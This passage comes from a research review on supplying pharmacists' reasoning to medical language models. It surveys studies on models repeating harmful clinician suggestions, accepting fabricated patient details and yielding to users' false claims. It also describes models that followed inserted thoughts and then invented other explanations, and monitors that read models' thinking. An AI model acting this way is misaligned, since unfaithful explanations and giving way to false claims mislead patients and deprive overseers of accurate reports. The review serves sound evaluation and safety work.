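Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of recent models in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They tested 21 versions of eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first assessed a case alone, then received it again with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and recommended next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis.

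The expert lists contained the correct diagnosis, while the misleading lists omitted it and recommended steps that an inexperienced clinician might take. On average, expert lists raised the share of replies containing the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points and misleading lists lowered it by 5.4 points, but the results differed greatly between models.

| Model | Change after a misleading list, in percentage points |
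|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17.2 |
| Qwen3, without thinking | −11.7 |
| Qwen3, with thinking | −3.9 |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | −10.4 |
| GPT-5, higher reasoning settings | −1.7 to −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.6 to −4.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning setting | +0.2 |

More thinking protected GPT-5 and Qwen3 but made no consistent difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Current models are newer than any of these, so the older models' large losses should not be assumed to apply to them.

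On these averages, a clinician's list would neither help nor harm the models overall if it contained the correct diagnosis only about 21% of the time, because the models gained much more from good lists than they lost from bad ones. That threshold is too low for a chain of reasoning. A model could get a case right by copying the diagnosis from the list, and Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate copying from better reasoning. The misleading list also only omitted the correct diagnosis, whereas a faulty chain of reasoning about warfarin would argue for the wrong decision.

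Clinicians graded each misleading reasoning step by the harm it could do, and the researchers counted how often the models repeated it.

| Model | Mild harm | Moderate harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.8% | 87.9% | 90.2% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.5% | 90.9% | 82.0% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59.3% | 48.5% | 37.7% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 39.0% | 34.3% | 31.1% | 11.1% |
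| Average of all 21 versions | 58.4% | 54.6% | 41.0% | 32.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro would probably have recommended most of the misleading steps it repeated even if the clinician had not supplied them, because its recommendations overlapped with those steps hardly any more after it saw them than before. GPT-4o's overlap, however, rose by 34.2%. A model can keep the right diagnosis on its list and still recommend something dangerous, and the recommendation affects the patient more directly than the list does.

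### A false detail in the patient's facts

The mistake may also be in the facts that come before the reasoning in the prompt. If software copied in another patient's INR, the pharmacist's reasoning could be sound and still lead to a false statement about this patient.

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 300 invented patient cases, each containing one fabricated test, sign or disease. According to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025), a reply counted as a hallucination if it endorsed the detail, elaborated on it or treated it as real. A reply that questioned or ignored the detail counted as a success.

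The models hallucinated in 66% of cases on average. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, at 53%, and a distilled version of DeepSeek (a smaller model trained on a larger one's output) had the highest, at more than 80%. A one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate lowered the average to 44% and GPT-4o's rate to 23%.

Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each word, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. This cannot help when the false detail has already made a false continuation the most likely. A hospital that lowers the temperature will get more consistent answers, but it may get the same wrong answer each time.

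Unlike a made-up disease, a pharmacist's mistake would probably resemble things the model had read in training. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a February 2026 study with more realistic errors. Researchers added one fabricated recommendation to real hospital discharge notes and gave them to nine models. One note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary advice. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, said that a claim's wording influenced these models more than its correctness did. If so, a model is particularly likely to accept faulty reasoning written in a pharmacist's professional language.

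The reply may show no sign that the supplied reasoning was wrong. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models answered questions from a graduate economics exam. A misleading passage cut the chance of a correct answer from 62.2% to 49.1%, but the explanations remained as coherent as before. Models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy as the others, unlike GPT-5 and Qwen3 in the medical cases.

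### When the chain is right and the patient objects

A model that readily abandons faulty reasoning might abandon sound reasoning too. For example, a chatbot with the pharmacist's original reasoning in its system message might correctly advise against ibuprofen, then change its answer when the patient writes that her cousin, a doctor, says it is fine when the INR is normal.

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, studied such exchanges in 1.2 million trials with five open models. They used 500 health questions and wrote one plausible false claim about each. The user made the false claim in the first message in some trials, and only after the model had answered correctly in others. Half of the trials had the verified answer in the system message. The table shows how often the models gave in despite having that answer.

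| Model | False claim in the first message | False claim after a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.02% | 0.25% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 0.10% | 2.02% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 3.13% | 8.20% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.83% | 9.17% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 1.61% | 11.96% |
| All five | 1.34% | 6.30% |

Without the verified answer, the overall rates were 3.73% and 7.80%. The second comparison understates the benefit, because the researchers challenged only correct first answers, and models without the verified answer would tend to get the hardest questions wrong and so not be challenged on them. After adjusting for differences between questions and models, Ping and colleagues estimated that the odds of giving in to a later challenge were 2.3 times as high without the verified answer.

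In later challenges, the models' odds of giving in were 2.62 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user was a layperson. Fake sources in a first message made the models more likely to accept the false claim, but fake sources in a later challenge made them less likely to. The type of question mattered even more. On questions about how common a disease is and who is at risk, the models gave in 13.7% of the time even when given the verified answer.

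These rates come from a single challenge, and a determined patient could object several times. GPT-OSS-120B was also the judge, so its own low rates rest on its judgments of its own answers, although the judge agreed well with a physician and one of the researchers on a sample. The system message contained an answer but not an expert's chain of reasoning, so this study can't show whether reasoning like the pharmacist's would help the model hold its position. It might help, because the pharmacist's second step directly rebuts the cousin's claim.

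### Telling the model to check

A short warning is the easiest remedy, but the results are mixed. It cut hallucinations by a third in the study of fabricated details. In a newer experiment led by Mount Sinai, brief safety reminders lowered the rate of potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% and helped 19 of the 20 models tested (Nordqvist, 2026, *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*). The experiment used prepared clinical instructions, so it does not show how many patients a reminder would protect.

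Yang and colleagues, however, found that an instruction to spot and correct mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 percentage points. Ending the inserted thought with "But wait, let me think again" added 15 to 34 points after incorrect thoughts and full-length misdirecting ones, but the models still reached at most about half of their normal accuracy. A warning may help more when the false material is in the prompt, where the model can treat it as someone else's claim, than when the model is already reasoning from it, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to settle this.

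Lopez and colleagues found a more promising warning, which was to state in the prompt that the clinician was uncertain. With this warning, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash recovered the accuracy they had lost to misleading lists and kept the benefits of expert lists. A pharmacist could easily mark doubtful steps, but this would not help with the false version of step 2 if the pharmacist felt sure of it.

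Another option is to run the model many times and keep only the recommendations that appear in more than half of the runs. Lopez and colleagues found that doing this across 20 runs cut the average repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. The filter removes a mistake only if the model repeats it in half of the runs or fewer. GPT-4o repeated 90.2% of the severely harmful steps on average, so at least four in five of them must have passed the filter. Twenty runs also cost about twenty times as much as one.

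### Self-reflection

In self-reflection, a model reviews its own reasoning and revises it if necessary. Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, tested this on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. The model first answered a multiple-choice question and gave its reasoning. A second prompt then told it to act as "a critical medical reasoning reviewer" and look for factual errors and logical flaws. It could revise its answer up to ten times.

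| Test | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | GPT-4o mini before | GPT-4o mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 87.8% | 88.8% | 74.8% | 76.0% |
| HeadQA | 91.4% | 90.6% | 79.1% | 79.1% |
| PubMedQA | 70.8% | 69.0% | 71.6% | 69.6% |

HeadQA comes from Spanish specialist exams. The changes are small: GPT-4o answered about 13 more of the 1,273 MedQA questions correctly and nine fewer of the 500 PubMedQA questions. It kept its first answer more than 85% of the time on every test, so the reviewer seldom objected. Further rounds did not reliably help.

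Both models are now old, and they were reviewing their own reasoning rather than a pharmacist's. Liao and colleagues got better results with self-critique on hospital notes, but their method also gave the model an example from a similar patient. A model that reviews its own work without new information has to find errors using the same knowledge that produced them.

Reflection can also go wrong in conversation. Ping and colleagues sorted the sentences in two models' reasoning by what they were about. When a user challenged a correct answer, the models abandoned it less than 2% of the time if hardly any of their reasoning re-examined it, and about 77% of the time if more than 40% did. Such heavy reflection was rare, and it may have been a symptom of wavering rather than its cause. Still, the pattern does not support a general instruction such as "reconsider your answer". An instruction to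 compare the patient's claim with the chain and the drug label would at least direct the model to the evidence.

### Letting the model disagree

The pharmacist's prompt could explicitly allow the model to reject a step, but the model might then reject sound steps too. With one arrangement of the sample conversations in the study by Sayin and colleagues, Mistral disagreed with the simulated physician so often that its accuracy fell from 58% to 46% as the physician's rose from 70% to 95%.

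The disagreement must also be clear to the patient. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians examined ten GPT-5 replies that addressed a false assumption in a patient's question. In three of them, the correction made up at most 5% of the text, and the rest helped the patient with the flawed plan. In a 200-word reply about ibuprofen, that would be at most ten words about platelets, with the rest giving dosage advice.

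When the model objects to an expert's reasoning, holding the reply and sending the objection to a pharmacist is safer than letting the model overrule the expert. In a made-up example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 chains of reasoning are faulty, and that the model objects to 60% of the faulty chains and 10% of the sound ones. It would raise 150 objections, of which 60 would be correct. If the model overruled the chain each time, it would replace sound reasoning with its own in 90 cases. If a pharmacist spent five minutes on each objection, the review would take 12.5 hours, and a careful pharmacist could correct the 60 faulty chains and leave the 90 sound ones unchanged.

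The reviewer should not be the chain's author, who might repeat the mistake. The other 40 faulty chains would still reach patients, and they would probably include many of the errors that the model shares with the pharmacist. To find those errors, someone has to check each chain against the drug label before it is used.

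## Whether the answer really depends on the reasoning

Checking a chain against the drug label protects the patient only if the model's answer depends on the chain. The case for supplying reasoning rests on a short argument:

1. The pharmacist's chain is sound.
2. The model's answer follows from the chain.
3. The patient can therefore trust the answer.

The pharmacist can check the first premise without running experiments. The second is about how a particular model behaves, so only experiments can support it. It concerns faithfulness, the degree to which the stated reasoning actually determined the answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts faithfulness with accuracy, which is only about whether the answer is right.

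The second premise can fail in two ways. First, the model may ignore the chain and answer from what it learned in training. Nobody would notice this with the patient who has a sore knee, because the standard advice is to avoid ibuprofen, which is also the chain's conclusion. But suppose another patient's cardiologist has approved three days of ibuprofen with a drug to protect the stomach, and the pharmacist's chain explains why. A model that ignored the chain would tell this patient not to take ibuprofen.

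The model may also follow the expert's reasoning but give a different reason in its answer. For instance, it might tell the patient to avoid ibuprofen because it will raise her INR. The advice would be right, but if her next INR came back normal, she might think she was no longer at risk.

### Controls that would test the second premise

A pharmacist's chain adds several things to the prompt, including a conclusion, the reasons for it, the relevant medical terms and a confident tone. If replies improve, any of these could be responsible. Each control below isolates or changes one of them.

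| Control | Warfarin version | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion without reasons | Step 4 with its explanations removed | Whether the reasons add anything |
| Reasons without the conclusion | Steps 1 and 2 only | Whether the model can draw the conclusion itself |
| Shuffled steps | All five steps in random order | Whether the order of the argument matters |
| One altered step | Step 2 says that the INR does measure platelets | Whether the reply changes where that step matters |
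| A chain from another case | A chain about warfarin and an antibiotic | Whether any expert-sounding text has the same effect |

The last control matters because models tend to defer to whatever text they receive. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), a study of models that interpret medical images, treats this deference as a confound in experiments that edit reasoning. Yang and colleagues used a version of the same control outside medicine by supplying irrelevant thoughts, which lowered accuracy.

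Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added one false sentence to each of 8,627 multiple-choice questions. The sentence either asserted that a particular wrong option was correct or gave made-up clinical evidence for it. They say no earlier medical study had compared conclusions with reasons on the same questions.

| Model | Chose the wrong option after false evidence | Chose it after a bare assertion |
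|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 63% | 73% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% |

The bare assertion was more persuasive than the evidence for all three models, and the gap was largest for GPT-5.4, the strongest of them. In the pharmacist's case, this suggests that the recommendation in step 4 may influence the answer more than the explanations around it. But the evidence was only one sentence, much less than a chain of reasoning, and no condition combined evidence with an assertion.

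The apparent source of the sentence also mattered. An assertion credited to an authority made GPT-5.4 choose the wrong option 71 percentage points more often, while one credited to the patient raised the rate by only 4 points. A pharmacist's chain of reasoning could lose much of its influence if it appears in the user's turn and looks like the patient's own opinion.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted and shuffled steps in 16 models' own reasoning. On 486 medical questions, deleting any single step changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer less than 2% of the time. But results varied greatly between models. On school mathematics problems, shuffling the steps changed the answer 2.4% of the time for Claude and 84% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini.

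Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning like Claude's "decorative", but a low score on the deletion test can also mean that the answer has several good reasons behind it and should survive the loss of one. If the pharmacist's chain lost step 2, for example, the remaining steps would still give good grounds for avoiding ibuprofen.

They reply that GPT-5.4, whose answers changed after 0.1% of deletions on a simpler task, would need at least 1,000 independent lines of reasoning to explain such a low rate. But their inequality makes 1,000 the maximum. Two lines would be enough, because deleting a step from one would leave the other intact. Deleting steps one at a time therefore can't distinguish a chain of reasoning that has no effect on the answer from one that supports it in more than one way.

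### When the chain contains the answer

Afolabi and colleagues also ran the simplest version of the conclusion-only control. They added a line to 100 MedQA questions, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B."

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a correct hint | Chose the hinted option when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 100% | 74% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 100% | 80% |
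| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 99% | 85% |

A one-line hint with no medical content was enough for a nearly perfect score. A hospital that supplied full chains ending in the right answers might have reported the same 100% and credited the pharmacists' reasoning. When a chain contains the answer, accuracy mainly measures whether the model copies it. The reasoning deserves credit only for improvement over supplying the answer alone, and the hint left almost no room for improvement on these questions.

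Withholding the answer is the obvious way to keep a model from copying it. In Cheng and colleagues' mathematics tests, weaker models that had to answer immediately from another model's chain of reasoning mostly got the answer right only once the chain included it. But when they could continue reasoning before answering, 88% of their first correct answers came before the answer appeared in the chain.

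Since the models could have solved some of those problems unaided, Cheng and colleagues also looked at 494 partial chains that did not yet contain the answer but helped a model with a problem it had failed alone. Roughly half supplied an approach and half supplied intermediate results. Reasoning can therefore help a model without giving it the final answer, at least in mathematics.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a related measure that gives no credit for a correct answer if the supplied text already revealed it. This measure would be harder to apply to the warfarin chain, because step 1 says that ibuprofen would make the patient more likely to bleed, which strongly implies that she shouldn't take it without saying so.

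Leaks are also more likely when the writer of the reasoning already knows the answer. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models stated the answer in the first fifth of their reasoning in 45% to 49% of chains when they had been shown it, compared with about 36% when they had not. Chains that a model drafts to justify a doctor's decision, as in Liu and colleagues' fertility study, could have the same problem.

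### Editing the question and the model's own chain

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest medical test of whether answers depend on reasoning. The audit covers 14 models, four sets of multiple-choice medical questions and about 364,000 answers. It uses 30 kinds of edit, 13 to the questions and 17 to the reasoning. The models wrote their own reasoning, so the audit does not test thought injection directly.

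Some edits to the questions changed a patient's age or sex, reversed the meaning of a phrase such as "reports fever", or swapped words such as "mild" and "severe". One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and Llama 3.1 8B correctly chose acetazolamide. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", the model still reasoned about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer.

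The table shows what happened after 10,615 such edits, for the 11 models whose reasoning the researchers could read.

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The answer changed 19.5% of the time, usually without the reasoning mentioning the new detail. An unchanged answer was not necessarily a mistake, since two clinicians who reviewed 197 edited questions judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. It is more telling that the reasoning mentioned the new detail only about a tenth of the time. A model could take a detail into account without repeating it, but when a second model judged the reasoning by meaning instead of wording, the 72.9% figure rose only to 74.3%.

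In the other half of the audit, the researchers kept the question unchanged and damaged the reasoning. They cut it short, deleted or swapped steps, changed a number or inserted an irrelevant sentence, then had the model continue to an answer. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and accuracy changed by at most 1.6 percentage points for 11 of the 14 models.

These edits were fairly gentle. None was designed to argue for a different answer, and the rule for changing numbers could alter the number that labels a step rather than one within it. The model also still had the question, so it could fill in a missing step or solve the problem again. Average accuracy can also hide changes, since it stays the same when as many answers become wrong as become right. Most of the models were small, and the newest of the three closed ones was Claude Haiku 4.5.

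Afolabi and colleagues got a similar result from stronger models with a different test. They had each model quote the words in the question that supported each step of its reasoning, then hid those words and asked again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. This tests whether the answer depends on the facts cited in a step, which is not quite the same as whether it depends on the step itself.

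Savage and colleagues had earlier suggested that GPT-4 might be explaining its answers after the fact, and the audit is consistent with that. Xu and colleagues call reasoning decorative if it does not determine the answer, and unfaithful if it also misdescribes what did. A decorative explanation can still be correct and help a doctor check the answer.

Telling a model to rely on its reasoning made little difference. Xu and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini to choose only an answer it could derive from the steps it had written. Its answers then changed after 4.4% of the edits that should matter, up from 3.2%, and after 2.5% of the edits that should not, up from 1.2%. The pharmacist's instruction to answer "from the facts and reasoning above" is still worth including, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

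### Inserted reasoning that models follow but do not mention

Hao and colleagues found that text in the thinking passage could have a very large effect on the answer. They gave three open reasoning models 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, in which one item almost always appeared. They then inserted a thought telling the model to leave that item out, with either an absurd reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (pseudoscientific groups have misused Einstein's name). Afterwards they asked the model why the item was missing.

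| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item listed, no inserted thought | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Item listed, absurd reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Item listed, plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Admitted the absurd reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Admitted the plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The models usually followed the inserted thought, but then often made up another explanation for their answer, such as that they had focused on a diversity of scientific fields. This is the second way the argument can fail. A pharmacist's rationale is closer to the plausible reasons, which the models acknowledged more often, but even with those, two of the three models usually gave a different explanation. Hao and colleagues counted an acknowledgment only if the model repeated the reason and presented it as its own, so their rates of acknowledgment are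 deliberately conservative.

Medical replies show a similar pattern. Linzmayer and Elhadad analysed 1,153 of their questions and found that the three models' replies mentioned the false evidence in 46% to 90% of cases but the bare assertion in only 7% to 27%. This favours giving the model reasons as well as a recommendation, because reasons seem more likely to reach the patient. However, some replies may have mentioned the evidence only to reject it.

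Researchers disagree about whether reasoning is unfaithful when it omits something that influenced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced it. A short reply to a patient has to leave out some reasons, so an omitted reason is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than a reason given in place of the real one, such as the claim that ibuprofen will raise her INR.

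A hospital that wants to catch hidden influences should check the thinking passage if it can. Linzmayer and Elhadad used a small model to look for signs that something other than the clinical evidence had steered an answer. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 78% of the steered answers when it read GPT-OSS-120B's thinking, but at most 32% when it read any model's reply. They wrote the small model's guidance using the same data, so it would probably do worse on new cases. Companies that sell closed models generally withhold the full thinking passage, so a hospital using those models has to rely on checking the reply, which is less reliable.

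### How both findings can hold

Xu and colleagues could damage a model's reasoning with almost no effect on accuracy, while Hao and colleagues could get a model to leave Einstein off a list by inserting a sentence or two into its reasoning. The difference probably lies in whether the altered text pointed to a different answer. After most of Xu and colleagues' edits, the question, the model's memory and the rest of the chain still supported the original answer, so a model would have given the same reply whether it ignored the chain or repaired it. Hao and colleagues' inserted thought named the item to leave out, and their requests had no correct answer that could conflict with the omission.

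A model can therefore be insensitive to the steps of an argument but very sensitive to an explicit conclusion. The pharmacist's reasoning might appear to have no effect on the answer for the patient with the sore knee, which the model already knows, but determine the answer for the man whose cardiologist approved ibuprofen. Medical evidence in a prompt can override what a model has learned. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), which uses "faithful" to mean sticking to the prompt, found this in nine leading models given counterfactual evidence about treatments.

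Reasons seem to affect how a model thinks as well as what it concludes. Linzmayer and Elhadad examined 40 cases in which the smallest model had adopted the false answer without mentioning the sentence that suggested it. They removed that sentence from the question, gave the model the opening part of its earlier thinking, and let it finish, repeating this with longer and longer openings. When the sentence had given false evidence, the wrong answer typically reached a 50% chance once they had copied about a third of the thinking. When it had only asserted the answer, this took nearly three quarters. The evidence apparently took effect early in the reasoning, and the assertion closer to the end. But models often settle on an answer late anyway, and the researchers had no ordinary reasoning for comparison.

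A hospital would learn most from test cases in which the pharmacist's reasoning conflicts with what the model learned in training. If the model gives the cardiologist's patient the standard warning, it is not using the pharmacist's reasoning. If it follows that reasoning, the hospital should repeat the question with only the pharmacist's conclusion, and then with one of the reasons changed, to find out whether the explanation affected the answer.

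### Scoring a model's steps against an expert's

The model's reasoning can also be compared with an expert's, which might seem easier than running these controls. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedThink-Bench for this purpose, with 500 difficult questions in ten areas of medicine, each with a step-by-step rationale by medical experts. Two physicians annotated each question, and a third settled disagreements.

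The models never see the expert's rationale. They write their own reasoning, and a judging model then checks whether it supports each of the expert's steps:

$$R = \frac{\text{expert steps that the model's reasoning supports}}{\text{all expert steps}}$$

A model's reasoning that covered four of the pharmacist's five steps would score 0.8. The judge's scores correlated well with those of human experts (0.68 to 0.87 across 12 models) when it had the expert's steps to check against, but the correlation was at most 0.27 when it didn't. A hospital could therefore use expert rationales to check a model's reasoning more accurately, even if it never put them in a prompt.

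The scores measure whether a model can produce the steps that an expert considers necessary, but not whether those steps led to its answer. The gap between reasoning and accuracy was sometimes large. Human experts gave MedGemma-27B the highest reasoning score, 0.759, but it chose the right answer only 38.4% of the time. OpenAI's o3 scored lower for reasoning but had the highest accuracy, 69.2%. Zhou and colleagues also found correct answers that followed flawed reasoning and wrong answers that followed partly sound reasoning.

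Part of the gap may come from how it was measured. Missing steps lower the reasoning score, so a model that gives a brief explanation can score poorly even if its reasoning was good. A program also extracted the final answers by matching patterns in the text, and any answer it missed would lower accuracy without affecting the reasoning score.

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) explains that better scoring would not show whether the answer depends on the reasoning, because a checklist verifies what the reasoning states, and a model can state everything correctly without having used it. Testing faithfulness requires an experiment that changes something and observes the answer. Accuracy cannot replace that experiment, since *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent relationship between measured unfaithfulness and whether the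 answer was right.

Thought injection makes the score even easier to misread, because a model with the pharmacist's chain in its prompt could score 1.0 by repeating all five steps and reach 100% accuracy by copying the answer. The pharmacist could still use the score to check whether the patient received the reasons, including the one about her INR. But the pharmacist would have to change a reason and ask again to learn whether the advice depended on them.

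## Which tasks and models gain or lose from written reasoning

Written reasoning that influences an answer may make it worse. On some medical tasks, models do better when they answer immediately than when they write out their reasoning first. Most of the evidence comes from models that wrote their own reasoning, so it applies only indirectly to the pharmacist's reasoning.

### Recalling, extracting and inferring

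Much depends on what the question demands.

| Task | Warfarin example | What a chain could add |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | Does ibuprofen affect platelets? | Little beyond the fact itself |
| Extracting information from a record | What was the patient's latest INR? | A rule for finding it, such as which date counts |
| Inferring over several steps | Can she take ibuprofen, given that INR? | The links between the facts, and the decision |

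Written reasoning adds little to factual recall. A model that knows how ibuprofen affects platelets can say so in one sentence, and writing more won't supply the fact if the model doesn't know it. In extraction tasks, the answer is already in the record, so a long discussion mostly creates chances to copy the wrong number. Written reasoning can help more with inference, because a model can have every fact right and still wrongly conclude that a normal INR makes ibuprofen safe.

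*Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* suggests that models also have the most to learn from an expert about inference. On a prenatal diagnosis exam, models did at least as well as the physicians on factual recall, and ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every matching question right. But on questions about patients' cases, even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below the chief physician.

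### Reading patients' records

*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, using text from health records, case reports and online consultations. The tasks included classifying notes, extracting details, answering questions and summarising. Each model did every task twice, once told to give only the answer and once told to reason step by step first.

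Reasoning first lowered the average score of 82 models (86.3%). The other 13 gained at most 2.2 points out of 100.

| Model | Answer only | Reasoning first | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.8 | 43.3 | −3.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2 | 42.1 | −4.9% |
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 40.7 | −8.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.9 | 36.8 | −7.6% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 34.1 | 36.2 | +6.3% |

The researchers reworded the prompts for four of the models and found losses each time. Some of the loss may come from wording, though, because they scored summaries and answers to open questions by how many words and phrases matched a reference text, so a correct answer in different words would lose marks.

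Weaker models lost a larger share of their scores, with an average loss of 9.9% for the weakest fifth and 5.8% for the strongest. In absolute terms, the weakest fifth lost slightly less (under 2 points, against about 2.4 for the strongest) because their scores were low to begin with. The relative pattern is also less certain than it appears from the averages, because one weak model, BioMistral, lost 46.9%. BioMistral also got worse with self-critique in the Med-HEAL study. Without it, the weakest fifth would have lost about 7.8%, less than the 8.6% lost by the next fifth up. It is still plausible that a model needs some minimum ability before written steps help, since some diagnostic templates hurt GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4.

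GPT-4o's loss from written reasoning grew with the length of the reasoning, from roughly 5% in the shortest tenth of answers to 15% in the longest. The model's direct answers to the same questions declined much less, so the trend probably isn't explained just by hard questions, which tend to produce long reasoning. The researchers didn't control the length, so this doesn't prove that shorter reasoning would have kept the answers correct.

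The losses were smaller when the reasoning stayed close to the record. A program listed the medical concepts in each, and the researchers calculated how far the two lists overlapped:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|C_r \cap C_x|}{|C_r \cup C_x|}$$

Here $C_r$ is the set of concepts in the reasoning and $C_x$ the set in the record. Suppose a record mentions warfarin, atrial fibrillation, INR and knee pain, and the reasoning mentions warfarin, INR and arthritis, which the model added. They share two concepts out of five, so the overlap is 0.4.

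Numbers and abbreviations were more common in the reasoning behind wrong answers, and an expert reviewer noticed models treating a patient's past conditions as current ones. Both findings are worrying for warfarin, because a patient's record may contain years of INR results and only the recent ones matter.

Written reasoning can help with some tasks that use medical records. *Enhancing privacy-preserving deployable large language models for perioperative complication detection* describes models that looked for complications in surgical records. Making them write their reasoning before the conclusion significantly improved the general models, while reasoning models gained little. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing*, reasoning models averaged 43% accuracy at detecting basic errors in reports, compared with 32% for other models, though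 the two groups may differ in more than their reasoning. Both tasks require judgement as well as reading, since deciding whether a fever after surgery is a complication, for example, takes more inference than copying out a temperature.

### Letting the model decide when to reason

If reasoning helps only with some questions, a model could use it only for those. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason or Not to*, tested a prompt called Selective Chain-of-Thought, which instructs a model to judge whether a question needs reasoning and to answer directly if it doesn't. The table compares this prompt with reasoning every time, for two small open models.

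| Test | Model | Accuracy, always reasoning | Accuracy, selective | Change in tokens | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeadQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.9% | 68.0% | +1.0% | −19.2% |
| HeadQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 66.0% | 71.7% | −19.0% | −17.6% |
| MedMCQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 56.7% | −3.3% | −26.1% |
| MedMCQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 52.5% | 52.7% | −23.5% | −23.2% |
| MedQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 64.7% | 64.0% | −7.8% | −29.3% |
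| MedQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 57.1% | 54.6% | −14.0% | −16.1% |
| PubMedQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 74.8% | 72.8% | +6.6% | −13.1% |
| PubMedQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 73.2% | 72.8% | −46.5% | −44.5% |

The prompt that let models choose whether to write out their reasoning saved time in all eight comparisons, but accuracy fell in six of them, and Llama used more tokens on two tests. Qwen's improvement on HeadQA was 14 questions out of 244, and could be partly luck because the models' settings let their answers vary. Zhan and colleagues give no results for answering every question directly, so we can't tell whether the models chose well or could have skipped the reasoning altogether.

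In a further experiment, Qwen's accuracy rose as its reasoning lengthened to about 200 or 300 words, then fell. The pharmacist's five steps total about 180 words, so they are not too long by that standard, but the best length may differ when a model reads reasoning instead of writing it.

A pharmacy could use the same idea to decide when to attach a chain. A patient who asks what warfarin is for doesn't need five steps about ibuprofen. The risk is that some questions look simpler than they are. A model might treat "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" as a request for a fact and give the right answer without explaining that a normal INR doesn't make the combination safe. It would be safer to have a pharmacist list the topics that always need a chain.

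### Good rationales that spoiled a prediction

Accurate reasoning can still lead a model away from the right answer. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to predict from people's health histories whether they would develop dementia within five years. The full dataset covered 42,566 people, of whom 8,802 developed it. Some models were trained to output only the prediction, and others to write a rationale first. The rationales used for training came from another model that was given the correct outcome.

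The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who develops dementia than to one who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over many training and output settings, models scored 0.734 when they only made a prediction, 0.604 when they wrote a free-form rationale first, and 0.592 when they wrote a stepwise rationale first.

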